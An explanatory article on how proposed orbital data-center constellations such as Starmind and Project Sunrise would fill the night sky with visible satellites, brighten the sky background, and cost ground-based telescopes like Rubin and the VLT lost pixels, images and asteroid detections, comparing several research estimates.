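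Unlike its rings, Starmind's shell would be scattered over much of the sky, as Starlink's satellites are now, but its satellites would be more crowded and much larger. Because their orbits are inclined about 30 degrees, they would never go much beyond latitude 30 degrees north or south. From latitude 50 degrees they would rise only about 10 degrees above the horizon, and from the polar regions they would not be visible. At low and middle latitudes they would fill large areas of sky at dusk and then disappear into the Earth's shadow, starting on the side away from the Sun. Boley and colleagues compare the rings and shell together to "overalls rotating across the sky."

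The rings' appearance also depends on how closely their orbits line up. Boley and colleagues simulated a tight version, in which every orbit in a ring crosses the equator at the same solar time, and a relaxed version, in which the crossing points vary randomly by up to 10 degrees (40 minutes of the Earth's rotation) either way. They included this variation because the companies' filings allow for some. The tight version produces distinct arcs with emptier sky between them. In the relaxed version, satellites cover nearly the whole sky whenever the rings are up. The number in view hardly changes, with 79,000 in the tight version of Starmind and 75,000 in the relaxed one.

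A widely circulated simulation of Starmind no longer matches SpaceX's plan. Lawler, Boley and their colleague Hanno Rein described it in an article that Asia Times republished. It showed tens of thousands of satellites visible to the naked eye from latitude 50 degrees north at midnight on the summer solstice. They had to rely on orbits that Jonathan McDowell had put together from SpaceX's first application. With the orbits SpaceX filed in May, hardly any satellites would be visible at that latitude and time. The rings would be at or below the northern horizon, and nearly all of the shell satellites above the southern horizon would be in shadow.

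### Counting satellites and stars

A count of satellites can include all those above the horizon, only those in sunlight, or only those bright enough to see. Pultarova (2026) reported in *Satellites now outnumber the visible stars above most towns* that more than 700 satellites are above an average mid-latitude town at any moment of the night. That figure includes satellites that are in shadow or too faint to see.

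People can see far fewer satellites today. Rayworth and colleagues pointed six sensitive video cameras at the sky over Ontario for 36 nights in late 2024 and recorded 24,812 passes by 5,118 satellites. They estimate from these passes that a person under a dark sky could see about 140 satellites across the whole sky in twilight, down to magnitude 6.5. Stars still outnumber them by more than ten to one.

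To make the same comparison for the planned constellations, Boley and colleagues placed every satellite at a random point along its orbit, discarded those in shadow or below the horizon, and used their sphere model to calculate the brightness of the rest. They wrote two separate programs, which gave consistent results. They took the stars from a sample sky in a standard catalog and dimmed them for the atmosphere in the same way. The table gives their numbers for the tight rings at 6 p.m. in midwinter at latitude 30 degrees, over the whole sky down to the horizon.

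| Brighter than magnitude | Starmind | Project Sunrise | Stars | Starmind satellites per star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,100 | 280 | About 1 or fewer | Thousands |
| 3 | 66,000 | 4,400 | 56 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 85,000 | 6,100 | 180 | 470 |
| 5 | 98,000 | 7,100 | 500 | 200 |
| 6 | 110,000 | 7,700 | 1,700 | 65 |
| 7 | 110,000 | 8,000 | 4,000 | 28 |

Buildings and trees often block the lowest 10 degrees of sky. Without that band, the counts at magnitude 5 fall to 79,000 for Starmind, 6,000 for Project Sunrise and 470 for stars. Project Sunrise would then have about 13 satellites in view for every star, even though it is less than a twentieth the size of the simulated Starmind. Twelve percent of Project Sunrise's satellites are in view at once, compared with 7 percent of Starmind's, because all of Project Sunrise's satellites fly in the rings that are overhead at that hour.

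The claimed ratio of about 100 satellites to every star is a round figure from this kind of count. The exact ratio depends on how faint a star the observer can see, so light pollution raises it. Under a moderately light-polluted sky, where the limit is magnitude 5, there would be about 200 satellites for every visible star. In a very dark place, the number would be closer to between 28 and 65, because many more faint stars are visible but barely any more satellites are.

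The claim applies to a particular time of day. At midnight on the same winter night, at the same latitude, the Sun is 83 degrees below the horizon and no Starmind satellite in the sky is sunlit. The claim also depends on SpaceX launching all 1.2 million satellites on its list. With one million, the figure of 79,000 would fall to about 66,000. The comparison is a ratio of visible points, so it does not mean that the sky would be 100 times as bright or that the stars would vanish, although Boley and colleagues say the rings could become more prominent than the Milky Way.

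The most important assumption is that the satellites are as bright as the sphere model predicts. If they were, about 7,000 of them spread over the same orbits would be enough to match the number of stars brighter than magnitude 5 at that hour, far fewer than the million SpaceX plans.

### Why other estimates are lower

Hainaut also modeled a million SpaceX satellites, but gave each one a magnitude of 5 at 550 km and adjusted it only for distance. Early in the night, close to 2,000 of them would be brighter than magnitude 7, including 247 brighter than magnitude 5. By comparison, he says people can typically see four to five thousand stars.

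The main text of his paper gives these counts for satellites of magnitude 5 at 550 km, but the caption to the picture of the counts gives magnitude 6. Magnitude 5 must be right, because a satellite of magnitude 6 at 550 km would have to come within about 350 km of the observer to look brighter than magnitude 5, and none of the satellites in his model flies that low.

The sphere in the other model would have a magnitude of about −0.5 when overhead at sunset, at a distance of 550 km. That is 5.5 magnitudes brighter than Hainaut's satellite, or about 160 times as bright.

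If every satellite became five magnitudes fainter, only those now brighter than magnitude 0 would still be brighter than magnitude 5. Based on the table above, the number of Starmind satellites brighter than magnitude 5 would fall from 98,000 to 5,100, a drop of about 95 percent. The extra half magnitude would reduce it further.

The remaining difference comes mainly from the time of evening and the orbits. Hainaut counted satellites with the Sun about 21 degrees below the horizon, when many have already entered the Earth's shadow. He also spread the terminator satellites over ordinary shells around the whole Earth, whereas the other simulation has them bunched overhead at dusk. His figure is a useful guide to how much dimming helps, but it probably underestimates how many satellites people would see when the rings are highest.

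A realistic case is five magnitudes of dimming, which would bring the sphere at 1,000 km from magnitude 0.8 to 5.8, close to the typical magnitude of 6 that Jangid and colleagues calculated from Starlink materials. Even then, at the worst hour, the full Starmind constellation would have about ten satellites brighter than magnitude 5 for every star that bright. From a very dark place, where people can see almost to magnitude 7, its satellites would still outnumber the visible stars, though by less. Project Sunrise would have 280 satellites brighter than magnitude 5, about half the number of stars that bright.

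Shane Ross's animations illustrate the same effect. In the version without dimming, 500,000 SpaceX satellites form brilliant rings over Blacksburg, Virginia, 80 minutes after sunset. In the version with Starlink-like dimming, which Scientific American presents as a best case, the rings nearly vanish.

How close SpaceX could get to that best case depends on whether it can dim the satellites enough to offset their size. If each satellite were only as dark for its size as a Starlink, it would shine at about magnitude 4 to 5.5. People in a city would miss most satellites that faint, but in a dark place on a winter evening they would be easy to see, and there could be tens of thousands of them.

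## Would the sky between the satellites become brighter too?

Yes, but estimates of the increase range from about 0.1 percent of a dark sky's brightness to more than 1,000 percent. The lowest estimates come from Hainaut, who modeled fairly faint satellites well after dusk. The highest come from Jangid and colleagues, who modeled brighter satellites and found that the increase peaks near twilight. The two studies also count different kinds of light.

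The first kind is scattered light. Air deflects a little of the light from every satellite, as it does moonlight, and this adds a faint glow even to parts of the sky without satellites. Boley and colleagues point out that the rings would therefore affect more of the sky than they cover.

The second kind is unresolved light, which comes directly from satellites that an instrument cannot distinguish individually. Similarly, the Milky Way looks like a pale band because most of its stars are too faint to see individually. How much satellite light is unresolved depends on the instrument, whereas scattered light affects every instrument.

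### Why a small increase matters

A telescope pointed at a faint galaxy also collects light from the sky in front of it. Astronomers can subtract the sky's average level but not its random fluctuations, which grow with the square root of the light collected. If the galaxy supplies S units of light per second and the sky supplies B, the signal after t seconds is St and the noise is about √(Bt). The ratio of signal to noise is

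St / √(Bt) = S √(t / B).

To keep this ratio the same under a brighter sky, t must rise in proportion to B. A 10 percent increase in sky brightness turns a 10-hour observation into an 11-hour one, and a 1,000 percent increase would turn it into a 110-hour one.

According to Hainaut, light pollution at the best observatory sites is below 1 percent of the natural dark sky's brightness, and 10 percent is incompatible with state-of-the-art work. The IAU adopted the 10 percent limit in 1979 (Kocifaj, Kundracik and colleagues, 2021, *The proliferation of space objects*). Hainaut rates satellite light as negligible below 0.5 percent, marginal from 0.5 to 10 percent, and bad above 10 percent.

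### The low estimate

For scattered light, Hainaut adapted a 1991 formula for the moonlit sky by the astronomers Krisciunas and Schaefer. The brightness that one light source adds to a given patch of sky is

B = f(ρ) × I × 10^(−0.4 k Xₛ) × [1 − 10^(−0.4 k X)].

- I is the amount of light arriving from the source at the top of the atmosphere.
- The next factor is the share of that light that survives the trip down through the air. Xₛ is the airmass toward the source, and k is 0.125 magnitude.
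- The square bracket is the share of light that the air along the line of sight removes from a beam. Looking straight up, where the airmass X is 1, it is about 11 percent.
- f(ρ) describes how much of the scattered light heads toward the observer, where ρ is the angle between the source and the patch. Air molecules scatter light in all directions, while dust and droplets scatter it mostly forward, so the glow is strongest near the source.

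Hainaut tested his version on moonlight and starlight. For the full Moon, it gave a sky brightness of about magnitude 18 per square arcsecond, as expected. For the stars, he used a standard catalog and multiplied its light by 2.2 to allow for fainter stars. Scattered starlight came to 4 percent of the brightness of a dark sky away from the Milky Way, which matches the share he cites from earlier work on the natural night sky.

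He then calculated the average number of sunlit satellites in each patch of sky and applied the formula to their combined light. For unresolved light, he added up the light arriving directly from each patch. The table gives his results for a million SpaceX satellites with the Sun 21 degrees below the horizon, as percentages of a dark sky's brightness. The lower direction is 30 degrees above the horizon on the Sun's side, where more satellites are sunlit.

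| Satellite's magnitude at 550 km | Scattered, overhead | Scattered, 30° up | Unresolved, overhead | Unresolved, 30° up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.94 | 3.7 | 9.5 |

Scattered light stays below 1 percent throughout. Unresolved light in the lower direction exceeds 1 percent even at magnitude 7 and nearly reaches 10 percent at magnitude 5.

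Hainaut's overhead values for unresolved light look too low. The density given for that direction is 0.58 satellites per square degree. Even if all of those satellites flew at 1,000 km, where a satellite of magnitude 7 at 550 km would appear at magnitude 8.3, their light would add about 1.4 percent to the sky's brightness rather than 0.6 percent. The value for the lower direction is consistent with the density in that direction. Correcting the overhead figure would push it past the 1 percent limit, but Hainaut's results would still be far below the high estimate.

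Older calculations for smaller fleets also predicted little brightening. *Analytical simulations of the effect of satellite constellations* (2021) found that about 60,000 internet satellites would brighten the worst-affected parts of the sky by at most about 1 percent. *Visibility Predictions for Near-Future Satellite Megaconstellations* (2021) estimated the satellites' light at 4 percent of the starlight, or about 0.7 percent of the brightness of a dark sky. Neither included scattering by the air, which Hainaut's work adds.

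ESO warned of a sky "three to four times brighter" in *Beyond the limit* (2026), its press release about his study. That figure is for 50,000 of Reflect Orbital's mirrors, each about as bright as Venus, not for data centers.

### The high estimate

Jangid and colleagues added up the light from every simulated satellite that was sunlit and high enough for the Rubin Observatory to observe. They divided the total by the area of sky they spread it over, then added the result to the observatory's own model of the natural sky. Their formula leaves out scattering by the air. It also counts all of the satellites' light as sky brightness, even the light from satellites that the telescope would record as separate streaks.

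The paper uses two nights in 2026 as examples. On 15 July, with almost no Moon, the satellites would increase the sky's brightness near twilight by more than 1,000 percent in four of the telescope's six color filters. The paper's conclusions give the increase as 3 to 4 magnitudes, which would make the sky 16 to 40 times as bright as normal. In the reddest filter, where the natural sky is brighter, the increase would be about 100 percent.

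On 29 June, under a full Moon, the increase peaks at about 150 percent. The satellites reflect no less light that night, but the percentage is smaller because moonlight has already made the sky roughly ten times as bright. On both nights the increase falls to near zero in the middle of the night, when most of the satellites are in the Earth's shadow.

### Adding up the light

A simple sum shows what a tenfold increase would require. The half of the sky above the horizon covers about 2.67 × 10¹¹ square arcseconds. If each gives as much light as a star of magnitude 22, the whole dark sky gives as much as a single object of magnitude

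22 − 2.5 log₁₀(2.67 × 10¹¹) = −6.57.

Boley and colleagues count about 110,000 sunlit Starmind satellites in the sky at the worst hour. For a round 100,000 satellites of magnitude 6, the combined magnitude is

6 − 2.5 log₁₀(100,000) = −6.5.

The two totals are almost equal, so the satellites would roughly double the light of a dark sky. The next table repeats the calculation for other magnitudes. Its last column shows the result of applying Hainaut's scattering formula to the same light, assuming that the observer looks straight up and the satellites are spread evenly over the sky.

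| Average satellite's magnitude | Added if all direct light counts | Added by scattering alone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 37% | 3% |
| 6 | 94% | 7% |
| 5 | 240% | 17% |
| 3.5 | 940% | 70% |
| 2 | 3,700% | 270% |

For the sky to brighten by 1,000 percent, the satellites would therefore need an average brightness near magnitude 3.5. For it to brighten by 3 to 4 magnitudes, they would need an average between magnitude 3 and 2. These are averages of the satellites' light, not their magnitudes, so a few bright satellites can raise them a lot. In the simulation by Jangid and colleagues, the most common magnitude is near 6, but 2.5 percent of the streaks are brighter than magnitude 2. If 2.5 percent of satellites were magnitude 2 and the rest were magnitude 6, the brighter group would give as much light as all the others combined.

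That makes an increase of a few hundred percent easy to believe. An increase of 1,000 percent would require bright reflections to be more common at twilight than over the whole year, as the simulation does find, or the light to be concentrated in part of the sky. Jangid and colleagues don't state the area over which they spread the light, and halving it would double the result. The figure of 3 to 4 magnitudes is the hardest to reproduce from the satellite magnitudes they report.

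The sphere model would give an even higher total. Boley and colleagues did not calculate sky brightness, but their counts for 6 p.m. in midwinter can be used to estimate a minimum. If every satellite were at the faint end of its magnitude range, their combined light would be more than 20 times that of a dark sky. The Sun is only 11 degrees below the horizon at that hour, so the sky is not fully dark and the increase people saw would be proportionally smaller.

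### Why the estimates are so far apart

The figure from Jangid and colleagues is most comparable to Hainaut's figure for unresolved light, since both add up light that arrives directly. For satellites of magnitude 5, Hainaut finds 4 to 10 percent, while Jangid and colleagues find more than 1,000 percent, which is 100 to 270 times as much. The ratio is 5 to 10 times larger if Hainaut's figure for scattered light is used instead, but that compares two different quantities.

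Part of the gap comes from the number of satellites in sunlight. With the Sun 21 degrees below the horizon, Hainaut puts roughly one sunlit satellite in each square degree over a little more than half the sky, or very roughly 10,000 to 20,000. Nearer sunset there could be 100,000, especially with the terminator satellites bunched into rings, which he left out. This difference in number accounts for a factor of 5 to 10.

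Brightness accounts for most of the rest. Hainaut's satellites would be magnitude 5 at a distance of 550 km, but they are mostly farther away, so they appear at about magnitude 5.5 to 7.5. An average magnitude of 3.5 is 6 to 40 times as bright. Together, the two differences give a factor of 30 to 400, which is enough to explain the gap. The studies describe different satellites at different times of the evening, and they don't contradict each other about how light behaves.

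### Which figure applies to which observer

For a camera on a large telescope, only the scattered light brightens the background. Hainaut modeled a camera on ESO's Very Large Telescope that can detect objects as faint as magnitude 25.7 in a 300-second exposure. The faintest satellite in his simulation would leave a streak as strong as a star of magnitude 11.6, far brighter than that limit, so every satellite would show up as a streak. Streaks also damage images, but adding their light to the sky brightness would count it twice.

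The last column of the table is therefore the better guide for such a camera. Satellites averaging magnitude 6 would brighten the sky by about 7 percent at the worst hour, well above the limit for a prime site. If they averaged magnitude 3.5, the sky would be about 70 percent brighter and exposures would need to be 70 percent longer, which is serious but far from a tenfold increase. The distinction stops applying only if streaks become so dense that they leave no clean sky between them.

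The total from Jangid and colleagues applies to instruments that cannot separate satellites from the sky around them. Many people monitor light pollution with such instruments, small handheld meters that measure a patch of sky about 20 degrees wide, according to Kocifaj and colleagues. A meter's reading would include all the light from satellites in that patch.

The naked eye is between these cases. It sees satellites brighter than about magnitude 6 or 7 as moving points, and fainter ones can merge into a glow. Kocifaj and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could tell a patch 6 degrees wide from its surroundings if it was about 7 percent brighter. Nobody would notice the 1.5 percent increase that Hainaut finds for satellites of magnitude 7.

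At the worst hour, though, 100,000 satellites averaging magnitude 8.5, each far too faint to see, would make a dark sky 9 percent brighter. The increase would be larger inside a tight ring, so the ring could appear as a pale band even if no single satellite were visible.

Hainaut's unresolved figure matters most for spectrographs, which spread light into its colors. This leaves less light on each part of the detector, so a passing satellite often leaves no recognizable mark. *Contamination of spectroscopic observations by satellite constellations* (2024) found that high-resolution spectrographs are "essentially blind to most satellites." At LAMOST, a Chinese survey telescope, a satellite's brief passage leaves only as much light as a star of magnitude 18.8 to 23.1, according to *Analysis of the possible satellite contamination in LAMOST-MRS spectra* (2023). That is far too faint for the instrument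 to register, but the light still enters the spectrum.

For a spectrograph aimed at one small target, this light arrives in bursts. With one satellite per square degree, each moving half a degree per second, a satellite would cross a target 5 arcseconds wide about every 24 minutes. Hainaut's percentages are averages over many such crossings, so a short exposure may contain no satellite light or far more than the average.

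### What a better study would calculate

A study could settle the question by combining the strongest parts of the existing ones. It would place the satellites in the orbits SpaceX has filed, including the terminator rings, and model each surface so that glints are included. It would report three amounts separately for each instrument: light recorded as streaks, unresolved light and scattered light. It would do this for different directions and seasons, and for every stage of the evening from twilight until the satellites go dark. All three research groups have published their code, so the main obstacle is the missing information about the satellites' surfaces. Jangid and colleagues say that the increase in sky brightness may be the greatest harm to science and urgently needs more detailed investigation.

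Kocifaj and colleagues estimated in 2021 that objects already in orbit brighten the night sky by about 10 percent, mostly because of debris too small to track. They extrapolated that figure from counts made in the 1990s. The glow itself would be hard to measure because it changes gradually across the sky and has no edge to compare against. They proposed recording the sky's brightness at dark sites over several years, which would also provide a baseline for judging the effect of new constellations. A collision involving data centers could add to the glow, because breaking large satellites into fine fragments would give the same material far more surface to reflect sunlight.

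## How much would optical telescopes on the ground lose?

In the most detailed simulation so far, the Vera C. Rubin Observatory would lose about 7 percent of its pixels in twilight to streaks from a full Starmind, and roughly 2 percent over the whole year. In another calculation, the same telescope would lose most of its images for hours each night. The results differ mainly because the studies make different assumptions about how much of an image a moderately bright satellite ruins.

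### What a streak does to an image

A satellite crosses a telescope's field of view in seconds and leaves a streak of light in the image. Astronomers cannot recover what was behind the streak, so their software marks its pixels as unusable. Pixel loss is the share of an image lost this way.

Even when satellites leave streaks in many images, astronomers may lose only a small share of the pixels. *Satellite Streaks in HETDEX* (2026) reports on a galaxy survey that used a telescope in Texas between 2017 and 2024. Streaks appeared in 7.3 percent of the observations, and in 22.7 percent in the worst month. Each streak covered only about 1 percent of an observation, so the survey lost at most 0.09 percent of its area.

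Brighter satellites do more damage to images. Each pixel in a telescope's camera turns light into electrons and stores them until the camera reads them out. A pixel in Rubin's camera can hold about 130,000 electrons. When a pixel saturates, the excess charge spills into its neighbors and leaves what *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (2026) calls a bleed trail.

A satellite has to be very bright to make pixels overflow, because it moves fast and is out of focus. At 1,000 km overhead, it crosses about 0.4 degrees of sky per second. The telescope focuses on the stars, so the satellite's image is blurred to about nine pixels wide. With Jangid and colleagues' values for the telescope and its red filter, a satellite of magnitude 6 would put about 12,000 electrons into the brightest pixels of its streak. It would have to be 11 times as bright, about magnitude 3.4, to make them overflow.

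Satellites much too faint to overflow pixels can still cause false signals. The camera reads each detector chip in 16 sections at once, and a strong signal in one section causes a weak false signal in others, an effect called crosstalk. A bright streak produces parallel ghost streaks, some in neighboring chips. Software can subtract weak ghosts, but strong ones are harder to remove. *Report on LEO satellite impacts on ground-based optical astronomy* (Kandula, Kelvin and colleagues, 2025) recommends the same limit as the IAU, roughly magnitude 7, because that is the brightest level at which software can still push the ghosts below the image's noise. At 1,000 km, the IAU limit is about 50 times fainter than the brightness that overflows pixels.

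The brightest satellites can ruin the data from whole detector chips. In April 2026, the Rubin Observatory took an image with two parallel satellite streaks, one of them overwhelmingly bright. The data from several chips were scientifically useless, and some failed the first steps of processing.

Jangid and colleagues turned these effects into simple rules. The last column below shows what each rule implies for one satellite crossing the middle of Rubin's field.

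| Kind of streak | What the model removes | Share of the image lost |
|---|---|---|
| Detected, but no pixels overflow | A strip 20 arcseconds wide | 0.2% |
| Pixels overflow | A strip 100 arcseconds wide | 1% |
| Satellite brighter than magnitude 2 | Every chip the streak crosses | About 8% |

### Why the Rubin Observatory is most exposed

Rubin has an 8.4-meter mirror and is starting a ten-year survey that photographs the southern sky repeatedly, usually in 30-second exposures. Many satellites cross its field of view, which is 3.5 degrees wide, or about seven full Moons side by side. Its large mirror and sensitive camera record even faint satellites. The camera's densely packed electronics also make it prone to ghosts.

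FORS2, a general-purpose camera on ESO's Very Large Telescope (VLT), covers about a thousandth as much sky in one image as Rubin does. Satellites cross this smaller field less often, but each one affects a larger share of it. A streak 5 arcseconds wide covers 1.4 percent of a FORS2 image, while one 20 arcseconds wide covers only 0.2 percent of a Rubin image. Rubin's wide field therefore protects it fairly well against faint satellites, but much less against those bright enough to cause ghosts across many chips.

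Rayworth and colleagues used their late-2024 camera survey to predict that satellites already in orbit would leave an average of 0.34 streaks in each 30-second exposure Rubin takes during twilight, or about one streak for every three images. That rate applies for about three and a half hours a night, evening and morning combined.

### A simulated year at Rubin

Jangid and colleagues simulated 998,240 satellites in Starmind's four higher groups of orbits. They combined these with one year of the observatory's planned schedule, which contains 108,011 images on 300 nights. The calculation has six steps:

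1. Follow one satellite from each orbital plane, and select every image whose center comes within 5 degrees of one. This quickly rules out images that no satellite could cross.
2. Follow all the satellites in the relevant orbits through the selected images, checking ten moments in each exposure. Record which satellites are in the field and in sunlight.
3. Work out where each satellite and the Sun are in the sky as seen from the observatory.
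4. Calculate the magnitude of each sunlit satellite from its body, solar array and radiators.
5. Spread its light along the streak, allowing for the filter, the satellite's speed and the blur.
6. Apply the masks, count overlapping areas only once, and calculate the share of pixels lost. If two overlapping streaks together would overflow the pixels, widen the mask there.

On an average night, about 60,000 streaks from sunlit satellites cross the images. Over the year, about 20 percent of images contain at least one streak, and in some periods more than 80 percent do. Most images (82 percent) lose no pixels, but one in a hundred loses more than 47 percent of its pixels, and the worst loses 96 percent. About 6.4 percent of images contain a streak bright enough to overflow pixels, and 0.7 percent contain a satellite brighter than magnitude 2.

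Most of the loss occurs in twilight, when it averages 6.9 percent a night, and evenings are worse than mornings. The average twilight image contains about 295 streaks, several hundred times as many as Rayworth and colleagues predict from today's satellites. For a few nights in August and September, the mean loss exceeds 30 percent.

"Twilight" here lasts until the Sun is 25 degrees below the horizon instead of the usual 18, so the 6.9 percent figure includes about half an hour of full darkness each evening and each morning. A quarter of all images are taken during this longer twilight. If nearly all the loss occurs then, the loss over the whole year is a quarter of 6.9 percent, or a little under 2 percent.

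The worst images result from many satellites crossing at once. In their conclusions, Jangid and colleagues attribute losses above 90 percent to "a single ultra-bright satellite crossing," but this contradicts their own rules, because one such satellite would cross only about 15 of the camera's 189 chips. Their example of an image that loses half its pixels has 507 streaks, 250 of them from satellites brighter than magnitude 2.

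### How reliable are the simulated losses?

The reported pixel losses look low for the number of streaks. A typical twilight image in the simulation has about 100 streaks. The narrower mask removes an average of 0.16 percent of the pixels per streak, so 100 streaks should remove about 15 percent after allowing for overlaps. That is twice the reported mean, and images with several hundred streaks should raise the mean further.

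Two features of the model might explain the shortfall. First, the paper describes most streaks as "faint," a class for which the model masks no pixels, yet 84 percent of the streaks come from satellites brighter than magnitude 7. Rubin would easily detect those, so the label cannot be right for most of them. If the program really left them unmasked, it missed much of the damage. Second, the model records a satellite's position only about every three seconds, which could cut off the ends of streaks because a satellite crosses the field in about eight seconds.

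The result is also too low for several reasons. The simulation leaves out the roughly 200,000 satellites below 600 km, which SpaceX plans to launch first, as well as debris and satellites travelling to or from their final orbits. The masks do not include crosstalk ghosts or the faint light that spreads far to either side of a streak. The model also uses every satellite's exact position, whereas astronomers have to work with imprecise predictions.

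Other assumptions could make the estimate too high. The modeled solar array is more than twice as large as the one in SpaceX's May filing. Jangid and colleagues also say their test for overflowing pixels probably flags too many streaks, because it uses a value measured for sharply focused stars.

### Why one or two magnitudes matter so much

Hainaut calculated the losses for FORS2 and Rubin, again with a million data centers. He started with satellites of magnitude 7 at 550 km, fainter than most estimates for SpaceX's design, and with the Sun 21 degrees below the horizon.

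FORS2 has a small field, but many satellites would cross it during a 300-second exposure. On average, an image taken straight overhead would contain 4.3 streaks, and one taken 30 degrees above the horizon on the Sun's side would contain 11.5. Each streak would spoil 1.4 percent of the field, for a total loss of 6 to 16 percent. The loss would peak at 28 percent when the Sun is about 36 degrees below the horizon and the telescope points at the edge of the satellite constellation, where satellites bunch together and move more slowly across the sky. It would stay above 1 percent until the Sun is 60 degrees below the horizon.

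Rubin loses less than FORS2 if the satellites are at magnitude 7, but its losses rise steeply if they are brighter. In the table, a value above 100 percent means satellites ruin the average pixel more than once.

| Satellite's magnitude at 550 km | Rubin's loss overhead | Rubin's loss 30° up |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1% | 3% |
| 6 | 39% | 162% |
| 5 | 1,160% | 1,950% |

The loss jumps because Hainaut counts an entire image as lost for each streak bright enough to cause ghosts through severe crosstalk. At magnitude 7 no streaks are that bright, at magnitude 6 a few percent are, and at magnitude 5 nearly all of those overhead are. An average of 11.6 streaks cross each overhead image at magnitude 5, and the calculated loss is 11.6 times the whole image.

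If one such streak ruins an image and the streaks arrive at random, the values for magnitude 6 mean that about a third of images taken overhead would be lost, and about four-fifths of those taken 30 degrees above the horizon. At magnitude 5, almost all images in both directions would be lost. ESO says most of Rubin's images could be "rendered unusable for several hours each night." Hainaut assumed 15-second exposures, but Rubin has since moved to 30 seconds, which by his estimate would double the values in the table.

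Under his rule, the losses in the other simulation would be much greater. The typical satellite in that simulation appears at magnitude 6 from at least 1,000 km away, so it would be about magnitude 5 at 550 km. If nearly every streak of that brightness ruined an image, Rubin would lose roughly 20 percent of its images over the year instead of 2 percent of its pixels.

The true loss probably lies between these figures. According to Hainaut, ghosts appear in the chip that the satellite crosses and in other chips of the same raft, a block of nine that share electronics. A streak through the middle of the camera crosses about five of the 21 rafts, or a quarter of the chips, so a single streak would be unlikely to ruin the whole image. But a typical twilight image has about 100 streaks, which would reach nearly every raft, so Hainaut's rule may be close to right at twilight. The loss depends on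 how well software can remove the ghosts left by satellites of magnitude 5 or 6, which neither study tests.

### Comparison with weather and equipment

Telescopes at Paranal, the site of the VLT, already lose about 10 percent of their observing time to bad weather and less than 3 percent to equipment failures, according to Hainaut. He considers satellite losses below 0.3 percent ordinary, because dead detector columns and stray particles from space cause similar damage. He calls losses above 3 percent bad and losses above 30 percent disastrous.

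By that standard, the FORS2 losses early in the night are comparable to the loss from weather. Hainaut concludes that a million satellites would make 10 to 20 percent of the field unusable and become the largest source of lost data. That comparison holds for the hours when many satellites are sunlit, but the weather figure is an average over all hours. The satellites' share would be smaller over whole nights, especially in winter.

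Rubin's simulated loss of about 2 percent over the year is closer to the loss from equipment failures. Jangid and colleagues describe satellites as one of several causes of missed observations, not the main one. But their figure does not include ghosts or the brighter sky, either of which could cause a greater loss than the masked pixels.

An annual average also doesn't show which observations suffer. Clouds can spoil any part of the night, but astronomers can usually try again later, whereas satellites spoil the same hours and the same parts of the sky night after night. Rayworth and colleagues therefore describe the effect more as a threat to particular kinds of science than as a general loss of observing time. Astronomers also take calibration images of the evenly lit twilight sky to correct for differences between pixels, and a satellite streak in one of these images can degrade all the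 data that depend on it.

### The search for dangerous asteroids

The program most at risk is the search for asteroids whose orbits lie partly or wholly inside the Earth's. From the ground, these asteroids always appear fairly close to the Sun, so astronomers can look for them only briefly after sunset or before sunrise, low in the sky on the Sun's side. The terminator rings would be in the same part of the sky at the same hours.

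One good image is not enough to discover an asteroid. Software must link several detections into an orbit, and a discovery by Rubin typically needs six. Suppose that each detection has a 6.9 percent chance of landing on a lost pixel, independently of the others. The chance that all six survive is

(1 − 0.069)⁶ = 0.65.

About a third of such sets would therefore lose at least one detection. If a third of images were ruined, as Hainaut's overhead figure for magnitude 6 implies, only 9 percent of the sets would keep all their detections. These are rough upper limits on the harm, because the telescope may observe an asteroid more than six times and still find it.

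Even without data centers, Rubin would miss many asteroids. *Assessing the Vera Rubin Observatory's Ability to Discover Asteroid Impactors* (2026) followed simulated asteroids on a collision course with Earth through the planned survey. Nearly all of them entered the telescope's view. Of those the telescope failed to discover, 66 percent were too faint or moved so fast that their light was smeared out. The other 34 percent were missed at the linking step, which matches detections of the same asteroid. Satellite streaks would make linking harder by removing detections, and a brighter sky would hide more faint asteroids.

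Neither Jangid and colleagues nor Hainaut calculated how many asteroid discoveries Rubin would lose. That would require adding simulated asteroids to the images and running the linking software with and without satellites. The evidence so far points to a serious risk to twilight searches, but it isn't enough to estimate how many asteroids would be missed.

### Other science at stake

A satellite streak may permanently hide a brief event, such as a flare on a star, which can fade within about an hour. Satellites can also imitate such events. A half-second glint of magnitude 16 looks like a star of about magnitude 20.5 in a 30-second exposure, easily bright enough for Rubin to record as a new object. According to Kandula and colleagues, astronomers did not yet have enough Rubin data to tell how common these false stars are.

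The survey also looks for extremely faint structures, such as the outskirts of galaxies and the streams of stars that galaxies pull from one another. The dim light beside a streak can affect this work more than the streak itself. It extends over arcminutes, well beyond the masks in the simulation, and software can mistake it for a real structure. When astronomers add many images together to see fainter objects, the leftover light can add up too. Kandula and colleagues therefore warn against judging the harm by pixel loss alone.

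Studies of dark matter face a related problem. The gravity of matter between us and distant galaxies slightly stretches their images, and astronomers measure this stretching to map the matter. Light from a satellite streak can spill past the edge of its mask and make nearby galaxies look stretched along the streak. Kandula and colleagues found that this error stays within the measurement's normal uncertainty, and that astronomers could cancel it by discarding galaxies within 2 arcseconds of a mask. But their workshop planned for about 100,000 satellites, and few participants expected more than that within a decade.

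## What would happen to radio, infrared and space telescopes?

Astronomers have already measured radio interference from Starlink satellites and found satellite trails in almost three-quarters of a sample of images from one space telescope. Their latest model predicts about 100 trails in each of that telescope's images if a million satellites, including data centers, are in orbit. They fear that heat from the satellites will interfere with infrared and Antarctic observatories, but have done much less to calculate this effect.

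Satellites stop reflecting sunlight in the Earth's shadow, but they still emit radio signals and heat. Boley and colleagues therefore expect radio and infrared astronomers to get no relief when satellites are in shadow. They say the same may be true for submillimeter astronomers, who work at wavelengths between infrared and radio.

At low latitudes, Starmind's rings would still set early in the evening, but some of its shell satellites would always be above the horizon, very roughly 30,000 of them at latitude 30 degrees. At midnight in winter, all of these would be dark, but many would still be computing. Radio telescopes also work during the day, so the rings would cross their sky twice a day all year.

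### Radio signals and leaks from today's satellites

In *SNIFFLES*, Indermuehle and Lourenço (2026) sort the radio waves from satellites into three types by origin. Intended emission is the signal an operator has permission to send. Unwanted emission is a by-product of that signal at other frequencies, such as exact multiples of the signal's frequency. Unintended radiation leaks from equipment unrelated to the transmitter, such as computers, power converters and the electronics that control solar arrays.

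Researchers tracked satellites from four constellations for 376 hours with the 22-meter Mopra telescope in Australia, at frequencies from 1 to 26 GHz. A satellite's motion shifts the frequency of its signal, much as the pitch of a siren changes when an ambulance passes. By comparing this shift with the satellite's known orbit, the researchers could confirm where each signal came from.

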